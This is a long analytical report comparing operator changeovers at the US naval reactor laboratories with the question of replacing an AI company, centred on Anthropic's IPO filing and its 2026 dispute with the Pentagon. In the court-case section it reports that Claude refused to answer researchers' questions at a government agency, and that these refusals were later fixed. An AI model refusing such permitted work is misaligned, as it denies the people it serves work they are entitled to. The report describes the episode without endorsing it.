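Staff losses in pay or benefits at a changeover were mostly small, or at least hard to prove. Fluor's transition plan promised "comparable benefits", a looser phrase than the "same" benefits of 2008. Just before the 2018 takeover, the department deleted, without giving a reason, a contract sentence that would have credited incumbent staff with 40 to 120 hours of medical leave, depending on length of service. The sentence may have been left over from an earlier change to the leave system, in which case nobody lost anything. The same contract change gave night-shift workers in Idaho a 25-minute paid meal break.

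The larger drawback for the staff is a narrower career. An engineer at an ordinary Bechtel or Fluor subsidiary can expect the parent to offer other projects, but Bechtel's Policy 106 restricted recruitment from the laboratories, and Fluor adopted a similar policy, with "zero-tolerance" for poaching. Laboratory engineers could presumably still apply to the parent's civilian business, but nobody there was supposed to approach them first.

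### Why Naval Reactors benefits more than the parent company

Naval Reactors keeps the people who know its reactors, many of whom it helped train, whichever company employs them. Bechtel and Fluor Marine Propulsion both recruited with this in mind. Bechtel wanted people interested in "long-term careers dedicated to the NR Program", and Fluor used almost exactly the same words ten years later.

Most of the staff have little to gain from impressing the parent company's headquarters, because promotion at Bettis or Knolls comes from inside the programme and Naval Reactors approves the bonuses and the highest salaries. The two general managers were a partial exception under Bechtel. They could join a company retention scheme for senior managers that paid out partly according to how well Bechtel as a whole was doing.

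The parent company benefits much less from the laboratories' staff than the laboratories do, because it cannot freely move them to other projects or take them along when it loses the contract. Fluor did find one small benefit in recruitment. Under its plan, the laboratories would try out promising candidates for an agreed period and could then release to Fluor's other businesses any they did not want.

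A parent company still has some reason to look after staff it can't keep, because their work becomes part of its record. Bechtel told the government that it put at least 0.29 per cent of the Bettis payroll into a bonus fund, to which Naval Reactors added up to 0.44 per cent. It had also extended the bonuses beyond the management team to 134 other employees.

Staff continuity clearly helps the parent company only when it takes over. Fluor could manage its short handover in 2018 because it did not have to recruit reactor designers or replace prototype operators. Continuity also helps Naval Reactors, because companies can bid without already employing naval reactor engineers. It hurts the incumbent, because a rival can offer the government the same workforce.

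## Did Naval Reactors' control, or the laboratories' performance, change with the operator?

The published audits do not show that any change of company weakened Naval Reactors' control, or that one company ran the laboratories clearly better than the others. They are weak evidence either way, because auditors examined different subjects in different years and never measured the same thing before and after a change. The largest failure they describe is a spent fuel building in Idaho, which was $1.31 billion over its first budget by 2022. It was planned under Bechtel, and most of the construction took place under Fluor. GAO criticised both Naval Reactors' supervision and the contractors' work.

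### The four changeovers side by side

| | Knolls, 1993 | Bettis, 1999 | Both, 2009 | Both, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | General Electric to Martin Marietta | Westinghouse to Bechtel | Lockheed Martin to Bechtel at Knolls; Bechtel stayed at Bettis | Bechtel to Fluor |
| Parent companies at the two laboratories | Two before, two after | Two before, two after | Two before, one after | One before, one after |
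| Director of Naval Reactors | Bruce DeMars | Frank Bowman | Kirkland Donald | James Caldwell |
| Field offices | Two | Two | One | One |
| Benefits | Unclear | Separate pension plan for Bettis staff | Old terms for the incumbent workforce, Knolls package for new staff | "Comparable" benefits promised |

Each time the operator changed, the laboratories kept the same owner, the same naval work and nearly all their staff, and Naval Reactors kept its right to direct the work. The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, and at each of the four changeovers the director had already held the job for at least two.

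The laboratories' workload changed for reasons that had little to do with the companies. GAO (1991) counted nine prototype reactors, seven of them operating, at three sites. One of those sites, at Windsor, Connecticut, is no longer part of the group, and only one prototype still runs. A fall in accidents or radiation doses after 1993 might therefore mean only that fewer reactors were running.

### The laboratories before the first changeover

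GAO reviewed both laboratories near the end of General Electric's and Westinghouse's time running them, after critics had alleged excessive radiation doses, unsafe reactors and careless handling of asbestos and waste. Most of the allegations concerned Knolls. The auditors invited more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors to contact them outside working hours about any problems. They also consulted two outside groups, the Government Accountability Project and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

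They read over 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports on the prototypes, took 57 air samples and traced 78 waste shipments from start to finish. In exposure records going back to 1967, they found no evidence that anyone had exceeded the federal radiation dose limit of 5 rem a year. Nobody had exceeded Naval Reactors' own limit of 2 rem since 1984. No prototype had ever had an accident that damaged its fuel.

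GAO had testified to Congress many times about problems elsewhere in the Department of Energy (DOE), but that year it called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE".

The review also shows how closely Naval Reactors watched the two founding companies. Its field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work between January 1988 and December 1990, about six a week. The company had to propose a correction for each fault and get the field office to accept it. At Knolls, government staff observed two prototypes a week for three hours each, sometimes without warning, and once a quarter they monitored the prototypes for 36 continuous hours. Headquarters carried out another 28 formal audits.

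A similar count for later years would be the most direct test of whether supervision became looser under Lockheed Martin, Bechtel or Fluor, but Naval Reactors does not seem to publish one.

GAO's main criticism in 1991 was about secrecy. Its auditors picked out 11 classified documents that they thought did not need to be secret, and Naval Reactors' reviewers agreed to declassify six and downgrade two. One of the 11 recorded a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO found no sign that Naval Reactors used classification to hide problems, but it believed that the secrecy had added to public mistrust, especially of Knolls.

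### Asbestos at Kesselring, and who paid

The worst operator conduct reported in the 1991 review occurred under General Electric. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos at the Kesselring site under Knolls' direction, and airborne asbestos exceeded federal exposure limits.

Naval Reactors appointed a five-member board of its own representatives to investigate. The board blamed fundamental weaknesses in the way Knolls planned, carried out and controlled asbestos work. Knolls then wrote new procedures and training modelled on its radiation controls. Six months after the board's report, Knolls assessed itself and found that the new programme met federal standards.

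The Navy personnel bore the health risk, and most effects of asbestos take years to appear. GAO's account mentions no financial penalty for General Electric. The government reimbursed the company's costs, so it probably paid for the new controls and for the plan to remove or seal the asbestos at Knolls and its other sites. Knolls estimated that the plan would cost $30 million over ten years.

This case weakens the idea that the laboratories were safer with a large industrial parent. General Electric had far more manufacturing experience than a company created solely to run a laboratory, yet its laboratory failed to manage a routine industrial hazard. Naval Reactors' response is better evidence about control, because it sent its own people to find the cause instead of leaving that to the company.

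### What auditors found under Bechtel

The Department of Energy's inspector general, who is independent of Naval Reactors, published four audits covering the period when Bechtel ran both laboratories. The auditors found weaknesses on the government's side each time.

The earliest, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Naval Reactors Information Technology System Development Efforts* (2012), examined the programme's modernisation of a business system. It found that neither Naval Reactors nor its contractors had properly considered buying existing software for the financial parts, and that the project team could not produce a formal analysis to justify building the system in-house. According to FEDweek, the programme had spent more than $10 million on the system.

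The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Naval Reactors' Cyber Security Program* (2013) includes a rare comparison between sites. It gives the share of staff who had missed the deadline for yearly security training:

| Site | Staff | Missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Knolls | 3,067 | 96% |
| Bettis | 2,572 | 30% |
| Naval Reactors Facility, Idaho | 1,212 | 3% |
| Bechtel Plant Machinery | 891 | 6% |

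Bechtel companies ran all four, so the company's identity cannot explain the difference between 96 and 3 per cent. Knolls had been under Bechtel only since 2009, and its poor figure might reflect habits formed under Lockheed Martin or a local problem with the training system. By June 2012, 10 per cent of the Knolls staff still had not completed the training.

Naval Reactors' field office had a worse record than any of these sites. In fiscal year 2011 none of its almost 200 federal employees took the training, because they lacked the software licences to open the course. The contractor in charge of the training did not know about the problem until the auditors pointed it out. The failure mainly exposed the government to a higher risk of intrusion. Hackers installed malicious software on an unclassified Naval Reactors system in January 2012, but the auditors did not link this to the missed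 training and saw no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

In about 2011, by the same figures, the government's field office had roughly one employee for every 34 that the operator had at Knolls, Bettis and the Idaho site.

A programme employee's complaint led to the safety audit. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016), the employee raised concerns with management in May 2015, resigned in July and complained to the inspector general in August. The employee alleged that the programme had not developed adequate safety analyses for all its nuclear facilities, had not updated old analyses, and had ignored the department's safety rules when making major modifications.

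The auditors found nothing to suggest that safety was inadequate and upheld only part of the complaint about updating. In 2011 the programme had compared its own rules with the department's nuclear safety rules, which do not apply to it, and found several major differences. It had dealt with two of these and written a plan to address the rest, but postponed the plan until 2017 in favour of higher priorities.

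Naval Reactors replied that its existing practices were at least as safe as the department's rules. The finding was also much milder than the same office's 2010 finding that Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, had failed to update or fully implement safety analyses for 5 of its 14 nuclear facilities.

The last of the four, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit Coverage of Cost Allowability for Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation* (2020), covers the five years before Fluor took over. Bechtel claimed more than $5.664 billion in costs. Auditors at the company and the field office found just over $911,000 that the government should not have paid, about 16 cents per $1,000 claimed, and the two sides resolved all of it.

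Such a low figure could mean careful bookkeeping or lenient auditing. To find out which, the inspector general retested 45 transactions and found no material weakness, but the review was limited and its sample was not random.

Naval Reactors supervises spending more directly than the Department of Energy does elsewhere. Federal auditors in its field office help check whether the operator's costs are allowable, a job the operator's own internal auditors normally do at the department's other sites. Government standards require an outside review of such an audit group every three years, but the field office had none in the whole period. Management argued that the inspector general's earlier work amounted to a "peer review relationship". The inspector general rejected this because its own checks had been much narrower.

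All four audits point to weaknesses that a change of operator could not fix. When Fluor replaced Bechtel in 2018, the field office that had gone without an outside review continued to supervise the laboratories.

### The spent fuel building in Idaho

The Naval Reactors Facility handles the Navy's spent fuel in a building more than 65 years old. That building cannot unload the long containers that have carried fuel from aircraft carriers since 2016, so the fuel is kept in temporary dry storage. Naval Reactors set out the need for a replacement in 2008. It approved the first construction budget in September 2018, the last month of Bechtel's contract, and Fluor took over the project on 1 October.

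GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024) traces what happened to that budget:

| Budget | Approved | Cost | Completion | Reasons for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2018 | $1.69 billion | Third quarter of fiscal year 2025 | |
| Revision 1 | October 2019 | $2.06 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Low unemployment and high demand for builders |
| Revision 2 | July 2021 | $2.33 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | The pandemic and unexpected ground conditions |
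| Revision 3 | October 2022 | $3 billion | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Poor work by the concrete subcontractor, and the need to replace it |

Fluor gave most of these reasons. The approved cost rose by 78 per cent in four years, and completion slipped by more than three years. Naval Reactors was preparing a fourth revision in August 2024. GAO also mentions increases of more than $2 billion, which probably include the expected fourth revision.

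It is hard to divide the blame between Bechtel and Fluor. The first revision came only 13 months after the original budget, and Fluor said it had struggled to attract subcontractors for foundation and steel work. The estimate it inherited may have been too low, Fluor may have handled the purchasing badly, or the market may have changed as quickly as the company claimed.

The third revision, which accounts for about half of the total increase, is easier to attribute because its main cause arose under Fluor. The operator had hired the engineering company Jacobs to manage construction, and other subcontractors did the building. In February 2022 an audit concluded that the concrete subcontractor had failed to carry out its quality programme. Work stopped for about four months, the foundation had cracks that needed repair, and Fluor had to move work from the subcontractor to another company.

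Fluor had already reported in an April 2020 audit that the construction subcontractor was slow to correct faults, and it reported much the same in a September 2023 audit. Some corrections were one or two years late, and some faults recurred. Fluor recorded its subcontractors' poor work and told the government about it, but did not get them to improve quickly.

### Fluor's explanations and Naval Reactors' reply

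GAO mainly criticized Naval Reactors for relying on Fluor to explain Fluor's own overruns. Project managers had signed each assessment of the causes, so none was independent. The Fluor division that audited the construction work ultimately answered to project management. Naval Reactors obtained an outside cost assessment from the Department of Defense in 2018 but did not update it for any of the revisions.

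A Department of Energy order requires independent analysis when a project goes over budget, but Naval Reactors follows its own version of the order, which omitted this requirement. Its independence from the rest of the department lets it direct the laboratories without interference, but in this case it also removed an outside check on the operator.

Naval Reactors officials replied that they oversee the contractors intrusively and do not need outsiders to do so. NNSA agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations but said it had already carried out the two that called for independent studies of the overruns and the quality problems. GAO disagreed, because people connected with the project had done or signed all the existing work. GAO's web page for the report lists all six recommendations as open, with status notes from November 2024.

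GAO was asking for an independent explanation of what caused the overruns, which would have helped Naval Reactors judge whether Fluor was managing the project badly or had been unlucky. An independent study might not have prevented the overruns, since the 2018 budget lasted only 13 months even though it had an outside assessment.

The government pays for most of this failure, because it reimburses Fluor's costs and an overrun does not reduce the fixed fee. Fluor may have recovered some money from the concrete subcontractor, but neither Naval Reactors nor Fluor seems to have said who paid for the repairs.

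The delay is also leaving the Navy with a growing stock of unprocessed carrier fuel, which officials expect to take until the early 2040s to process. Under an agreement with the Navy, Idaho can charge $60,000 a day if the Navy does not move fuel from pools into dry storage on time.

### Would Bechtel have done better?

Bechtel's record on a similar project suggests that the laboratories' performance might not have changed with the operator. Bechtel National is the main construction contractor for the Uranium Processing Facility at the Y-12 weapons plant. According to ENR, the budget for the main building there rose 59 per cent, from about $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion, and the building's completion date moved from December 2025 to January 2032.

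The percentages show that a large nuclear building can go far over budget under either company, but the two buildings differ too much to rank the companies this way. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports the same problem across NNSA's construction work. By December 2025, NNSA had not fully carried out eight of at least 21 earlier GAO recommendations for improving that work.

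If overruns are common throughout NNSA, their causes probably include some that the companies share, such as a shortage of builders qualified for nuclear work, optimistic early estimates and a customer that pays the extra costs, and replacing Fluor would not remove any of these.

### Who pays for old contamination?

The government pays to clean up the sites, whichever company was running them when the contamination occurred. In its accounts for fiscal year 2025, Naval Reactors estimated the future cost at $6.5 billion, according to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026). Legis1, a website that follows Congress, breaks this down into $2.0 billion for the Idaho site, $1.8 billion for Kesselring, $1.4 billion for Knolls and $1.3 billion for Bettis.

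Some of the laboratories' environmental problems date from the founding companies. Under General Electric, Knolls and Kesselring buried chemical waste in landfills until 1978. At Bettis, under Westinghouse, auditors in 1991 found the solvent tetrachloroethylene in groundwater at levels above drinking water standards, although nobody drank that water. Pennsylvania had issued a notice of violation over Bettis's old disposal practices in 1990.

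The $6.5 billion figure cannot be used to judge any operator's conduct. It includes the ordinary cost of demolishing reactors and buildings at the end of their lives, among them some still in use, and Naval Reactors describes it as an upper limit.

Comparing incidents at Knolls before and after Bechtel took over in 2009 could mislead, because a simple count would include a 2010 radiological release from work that another company was doing. The Department of Energy had hired that company to demolish old plutonium research buildings, which the Atomic Energy Commission used from 1950 to 1954, before the whole laboratory had joined the naval programme. Weapons Complex Monitor reports that the demolition caused the release and ran past its target date of November 2011, partly because of a hurricane. It also reports that the department and the contractor never agreed who was responsible for the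 extra costs.

The clean-up is also the one clear case in which the government changed its own side of the arrangement. In 2019 Naval Reactors agreed that the Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management would demolish Naval Reactors' old facilities. Naval Reactors prepares each site, pays for the work and hands over control while that office's contractor demolishes the buildings.

The first demolition, of the prototype for the first nuclear submarine, cost about $117 million, compared with an estimated $870 million under Naval Reactors. All the planned work is expected to cost about $1 billion, compared with $5.8 billion under Naval Reactors. Naval Reactors officials attribute the savings mainly to the other office's experienced contractors. They also say that their own stricter radiation rules, which suit a working laboratory, had made demolition slow and expensive.

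The saving is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the larger estimate was deliberately cautious and did not directly represent what Naval Reactors would have spent. Naval Reactors also expects to be $64 million to $82 million short each year from 2031 to 2035, so it is too early to count on the full saving. Even so, no change of operator at the laboratories has produced a measured difference this large. This suggests that, at least for demolition, the government's rules and choice of contractors can affect costs more than which parent company runs the laboratories.

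### Could control have weakened without anyone noticing?

The best evidence that Naval Reactors kept control is that it replaced the company at one or both laboratories in 1999, 2009 and 2018, and the work apparently continued each time. The auditors' complaints also suggest this, since they mostly concern things that Naval Reactors put off or failed to check, rather than an operator refusing an instruction.

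One possible sign of weaker supervision is that Naval Reactors sent its own board to investigate General Electric's laboratory after the asbestos exposures of 1986, but let Fluor identify the causes of the overruns in Idaho. The two problems were very different, however. Naval Reactors has always put radiation and health hazards first, and it may never have investigated budgets as thoroughly. Eight years before the first changeover, GAO's *Overpricing on Naval Nuclear Contract* (1985) questioned the prices that the Pittsburgh and Schenectady offices accepted for reactor cores, including more than $3 million in profits that one division of a supplier earned from another.

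Four changeovers are too few, and too alike, to support a general rule. Naval Reactors had the same legal powers and an experienced director each time, so the record cannot show whether its control survived because the operator matters little or because Naval Reactors was unusually strong.

Much of the evidence is also not public. Naval Reactors does not publish its yearly assessments of the operator, and it is exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversee other nuclear sites. It does report radiation exposures every year, and these could be compared before and after each change of operator, but low doses would mainly reflect Naval Reactors' own limits and monitoring, which apply to every operator. A company could also keep doses low while its engineering advice slowly got worse.

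Poor engineering advice could take decades to become visible. The reactor in a Virginia-class submarine is meant to last the ship's planned 33 years without refuelling, so a mistake made at Knolls in 2010 might not appear until the 2040s. Knolls designed the Columbia-class reactor long after General Electric had left, so that reactor would be a better test of the later companies. But Bechtel and Fluor have both run Knolls during its development, and no Columbia-class submarine is in service yet, so the reactor's performance at sea cannot be used to judge either company.

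The effects of losing an industrial parent could take just as long to appear. An engineer who joined Knolls from university in 1990 learned the job under General Electric and would now be about 60. Engineers like this carried the founding companies' experience through every changeover so far, and most of them will retire within a few years. Naval Reactors can reasonably reply that the laboratories have trained their own staff for decades and that its own engineers check the designs. Neither view can yet be tested against a reactor designed entirely by people who never worked under the founding companies.

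## Could a government replace a company running an AI laboratory in the same way?

A government could not replace one of today's leading AI companies the way Naval Reactors replaced Bechtel, because the companies own their laboratories. It can stop buying a company's models, as the US defence department did in 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but Anthropic kept its models, researchers and research programme. To change the operator and keep the laboratory, a government would first need to own most of the laboratory.

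### What made the naval operators replaceable

The naval record suggests six conditions:

- The government owned the sites, the equipment and the results of the work.
- Almost all the staff moved to the new operator.
- One customer, the naval programme, set the work.
- Naval Reactors had engineers who could judge the work.
- Another company was willing to bid.
- The new operator had time to take over, from 81 days in 2018 to about six months in 1998–1999.

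The Knolls changeovers in 1993 and 1995 did not meet all six, because nobody else could bid. A rival bidder matters when the government wants to choose the replacement itself.

Anthropic is the easiest AI company to test against these conditions because it had to publish details of its ownership, customers and suppliers before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### Who owns an AI laboratory?

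The most valuable thing in an AI laboratory is probably the weights of its newest model, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anthropic holds Claude's weights and training code, and its customers normally pay only to use the model. Some companies publish the weights of some models, which lets anyone run those models but gives nobody a right to the company's next one.

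Training data would be harder to hand over than weights. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), users of Claude's consumer plans have decided since 2025 whether Anthropic may train on their chats, and the company keeps the data for five years if they agree. Their permission might not cover a company that a government put in Anthropic's place. Anthropic also warned investors about copyright disputes over training data, which a new operator could inherit.

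Anthropic rents most of its computing power. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* give the largest commitments in the company's filing:

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google Cloud | About $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
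| Amazon Web Services | At least $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft Azure | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. That is about $37 billion a year, almost as much as the combined ceiling on Fluor's two naval contracts over ten years. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Barron's put all of Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. A New York Times count reached at most $807 billion, and some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower.

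Anthropic also plans to run data centres itself, but in buildings that other companies own. By June 2026 it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US sites with over one gigawatt of combined capacity, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). In August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own a new business that builds data centres and leases them to Anthropic. The address Anthropic gives regulators as its principal office is a mail drop in San Francisco. A government that took over the company would get contracts with landlords and cloud companies, and very little property like the Bettis site.

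The answer would differ at Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which own many of their data centres. But Google and Meta use the same buildings for search, advertising and social media, so a government could not easily take the AI laboratory without taking those businesses too.

Buying control of Anthropic on the stock market would not work either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Congress could take the company by law, but the Constitution requires fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Atomic Energy Commission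 avoided this problem at Bettis because in January 1949 it got the right to buy the site, before Westinghouse had done any reactor work there.

### Would the staff move across?

The best-known test of staff loyalty at an AI company came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

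OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff could do the same work at Microsoft, which already hosted OpenAI's models, held a licence to its technology and had plenty of money. Naval reactor engineers have never had a choice like this. The United States has one buyer of naval reactors, and since 2009 a single company has employed the people who design them. An engineer who refused Fluor's offer in 2018 could not do the same work for a competitor.

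The letter does not prove that 700 people would have left. Employees gave up nothing by signing, and many signatories had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at the time. But the threat was enough to reverse the decision.

Shares now tie people to their company more than they did in 2023. Each of Anthropic's founders holds between 230 million and 246 million shares, worth roughly $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company also created a class of shares that gives employees votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

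A growing part of an AI laboratory's workforce also consists of the company's own models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Much of that code may be routine, so the engineers are not necessarily 45 times as productive.

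If Anthropic left a government laboratory and took Claude with it, the new operator would lose Claude's contributions even if every human employee stayed. If the government kept a working copy, the model, unlike the human employees, could not resign. Any plan for a changeover therefore has to count the model's weights as staff as well as property.

### Customers, officials and rivals

Bettis and Knolls work almost entirely for one programme. Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest customers together made up about 25 per cent, and that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of that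 in those nine months, the contract would have made up about 0.6 per cent of revenue.

A company in that position can refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, while Fluor's naval operator depends on the government for almost all its money.

The commercial customers would also complicate a takeover. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its computing commitments are fixed. If a government ordered the laboratory to drop commercial work, the revenue from it would end but the computing bills would still be due.

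No government has people inside an AI company with the authority and experience of the staff in a Naval Reactors field office. The American and British governments have institutes that test AI models, a much narrower job than directing the research behind them. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could watch the research much as a field office does but could not tell the company what to do.

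The condition that AI meets best is having other companies that could bid. At least five American companies build advanced models, whereas only two companies bid for the naval laboratories in 2018. But a rival that took over Anthropic's laboratory would learn how its competitor works, and would probably value that knowledge more than the fee. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Barron's, these customers probably include other laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. When Bechtel replaced Lockheed Martin at Knolls, the government owned the methods, and Bechtel could not use them elsewhere without permission.

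An engineering company without its own AI models could also bid, as Fluor did without any naval reactor experience. This would work only if the researchers stayed and the government could direct them.

### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a government replacing an AI supplier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
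| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses to remove two limits on military use, and President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using its technology |
| 3 March | The Pentagon bars Anthropic from its supply chain under two separate laws |
| Mid-June | The Pentagon says it has moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules against one of the two designations |
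| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 30 September | The Pentagon's deadline for ending all activities that involve Anthropic |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The dispute was about who decides what a model may do. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader limits in November, when he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply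 Chain Risk* (2026).

By then the armed forces were already using Claude in classified systems. Adevărul cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks failed.

Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon had suggested it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. It cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred its other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

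The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That gave it almost seven months from the decision of 3 March, more than twice as long as Fluor had to take over both naval laboratories.

In June the Pentagon announced that it would use several AI providers and "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The department said it had moved two-thirds of its workflows, but it said so during a public quarrel, and it is unclear how it defined a workflow. It is also unclear which company took over which work, or whether the new models performed as well as the old ones.

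The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The one at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation made under that law. She called it unlawful retaliation, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, and wrote that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

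In the Washington case, the appeals court held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent, because the other law covers manipulation by "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The majority found this concern reasonable and excused the Pentagon for skipping the procedures the law requires before a designation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

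*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) adds two facts that weaken the government's case. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Lawyers drop arguments for many reasons, but this argument concerned a basic technical fact about a system the Pentagon was already using. Naval Reactors' engineers would be expected to know the equivalent fact about a reactor.

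The Washington designation remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that if the ruling stands, the Pentagon could punish any American company for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

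On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was still using Claude. He said it was not using it for war activities or supply-chain work, so some offices may still use it for other things. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, and said the whole government was dealing with it. So the government still had to deal with what the company's laboratory produced after excluding the company from defence work.

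Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed that figure, and the company still raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November.

### Buying a service and running a laboratory

The Pentagon replaced a tool. Naval Reactors replaced the company that employed its designers, which is a different operation.

| | Bettis and Knolls, 2018 | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 |
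|---|---|---|
| What the government paid for | The running of its own laboratories | The use of a company's model |
| What the government kept | The sites, the designs and nearly all the staff | Its own data and computer systems |
| What the company kept | Its management record and some restricted knowledge | The model, the staff and the research |
| Who decided how to use the results | Naval Reactors | Both sides, by negotiating terms of use |
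| Time for the change | 81 days | Almost seven months |

Changing an AI service is easier in one respect than changing the company that runs a laboratory. The Pentagon could move work to other models piece by piece, and could go back to Claude for some tasks if a substitute failed, whereas Fluor had to take over everything at the naval laboratories on 1 October 2018.

But a customer has much less control over the next product. Naval Reactors can tell Knolls what to design and refuse its work plans. The Pentagon could reject Claude, but it could not tell Anthropic how to train the next version. Its strongest option was to stop buying Claude and make its contractors stop too. Bechtel Plant Machinery is a closer naval comparison, because Bechtel owns it outright and kept it after losing the laboratories. However, the Pentagon had several other AI suppliers, whereas the Navy has found no other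 company that can do Bechtel Plant Machinery's work.

### Proposals for a public AI project

Several writers have proposed that governments build advanced AI themselves and use companies as contractors. They have written much more about whether to start such a project than about how to change the contractor later.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most official proposal in its 2024 annual report. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation did not settle who would own the resulting models. Unless ownership is settled, a long contract could leave the government as dependent on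 its contractor as any other customer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a similar project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought companies might join it through defence contracts or a joint venture with the government, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement resembles Knolls in 1950, when the government took over the direction of a laboratory that General Electric had started for its own purposes and would run for another 43 years.

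Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government is unlikely to take full ownership of the AI companies. They expected it to increase its control in steps, through measures such as security requirements, closer oversight and influence over management. These could give officials some of the powers in the naval contracts, but the laboratory would still belong to the company. If the company performed badly, the government could fine it, restrict it or press for new managers, but could not invite bids to run the laboratory.

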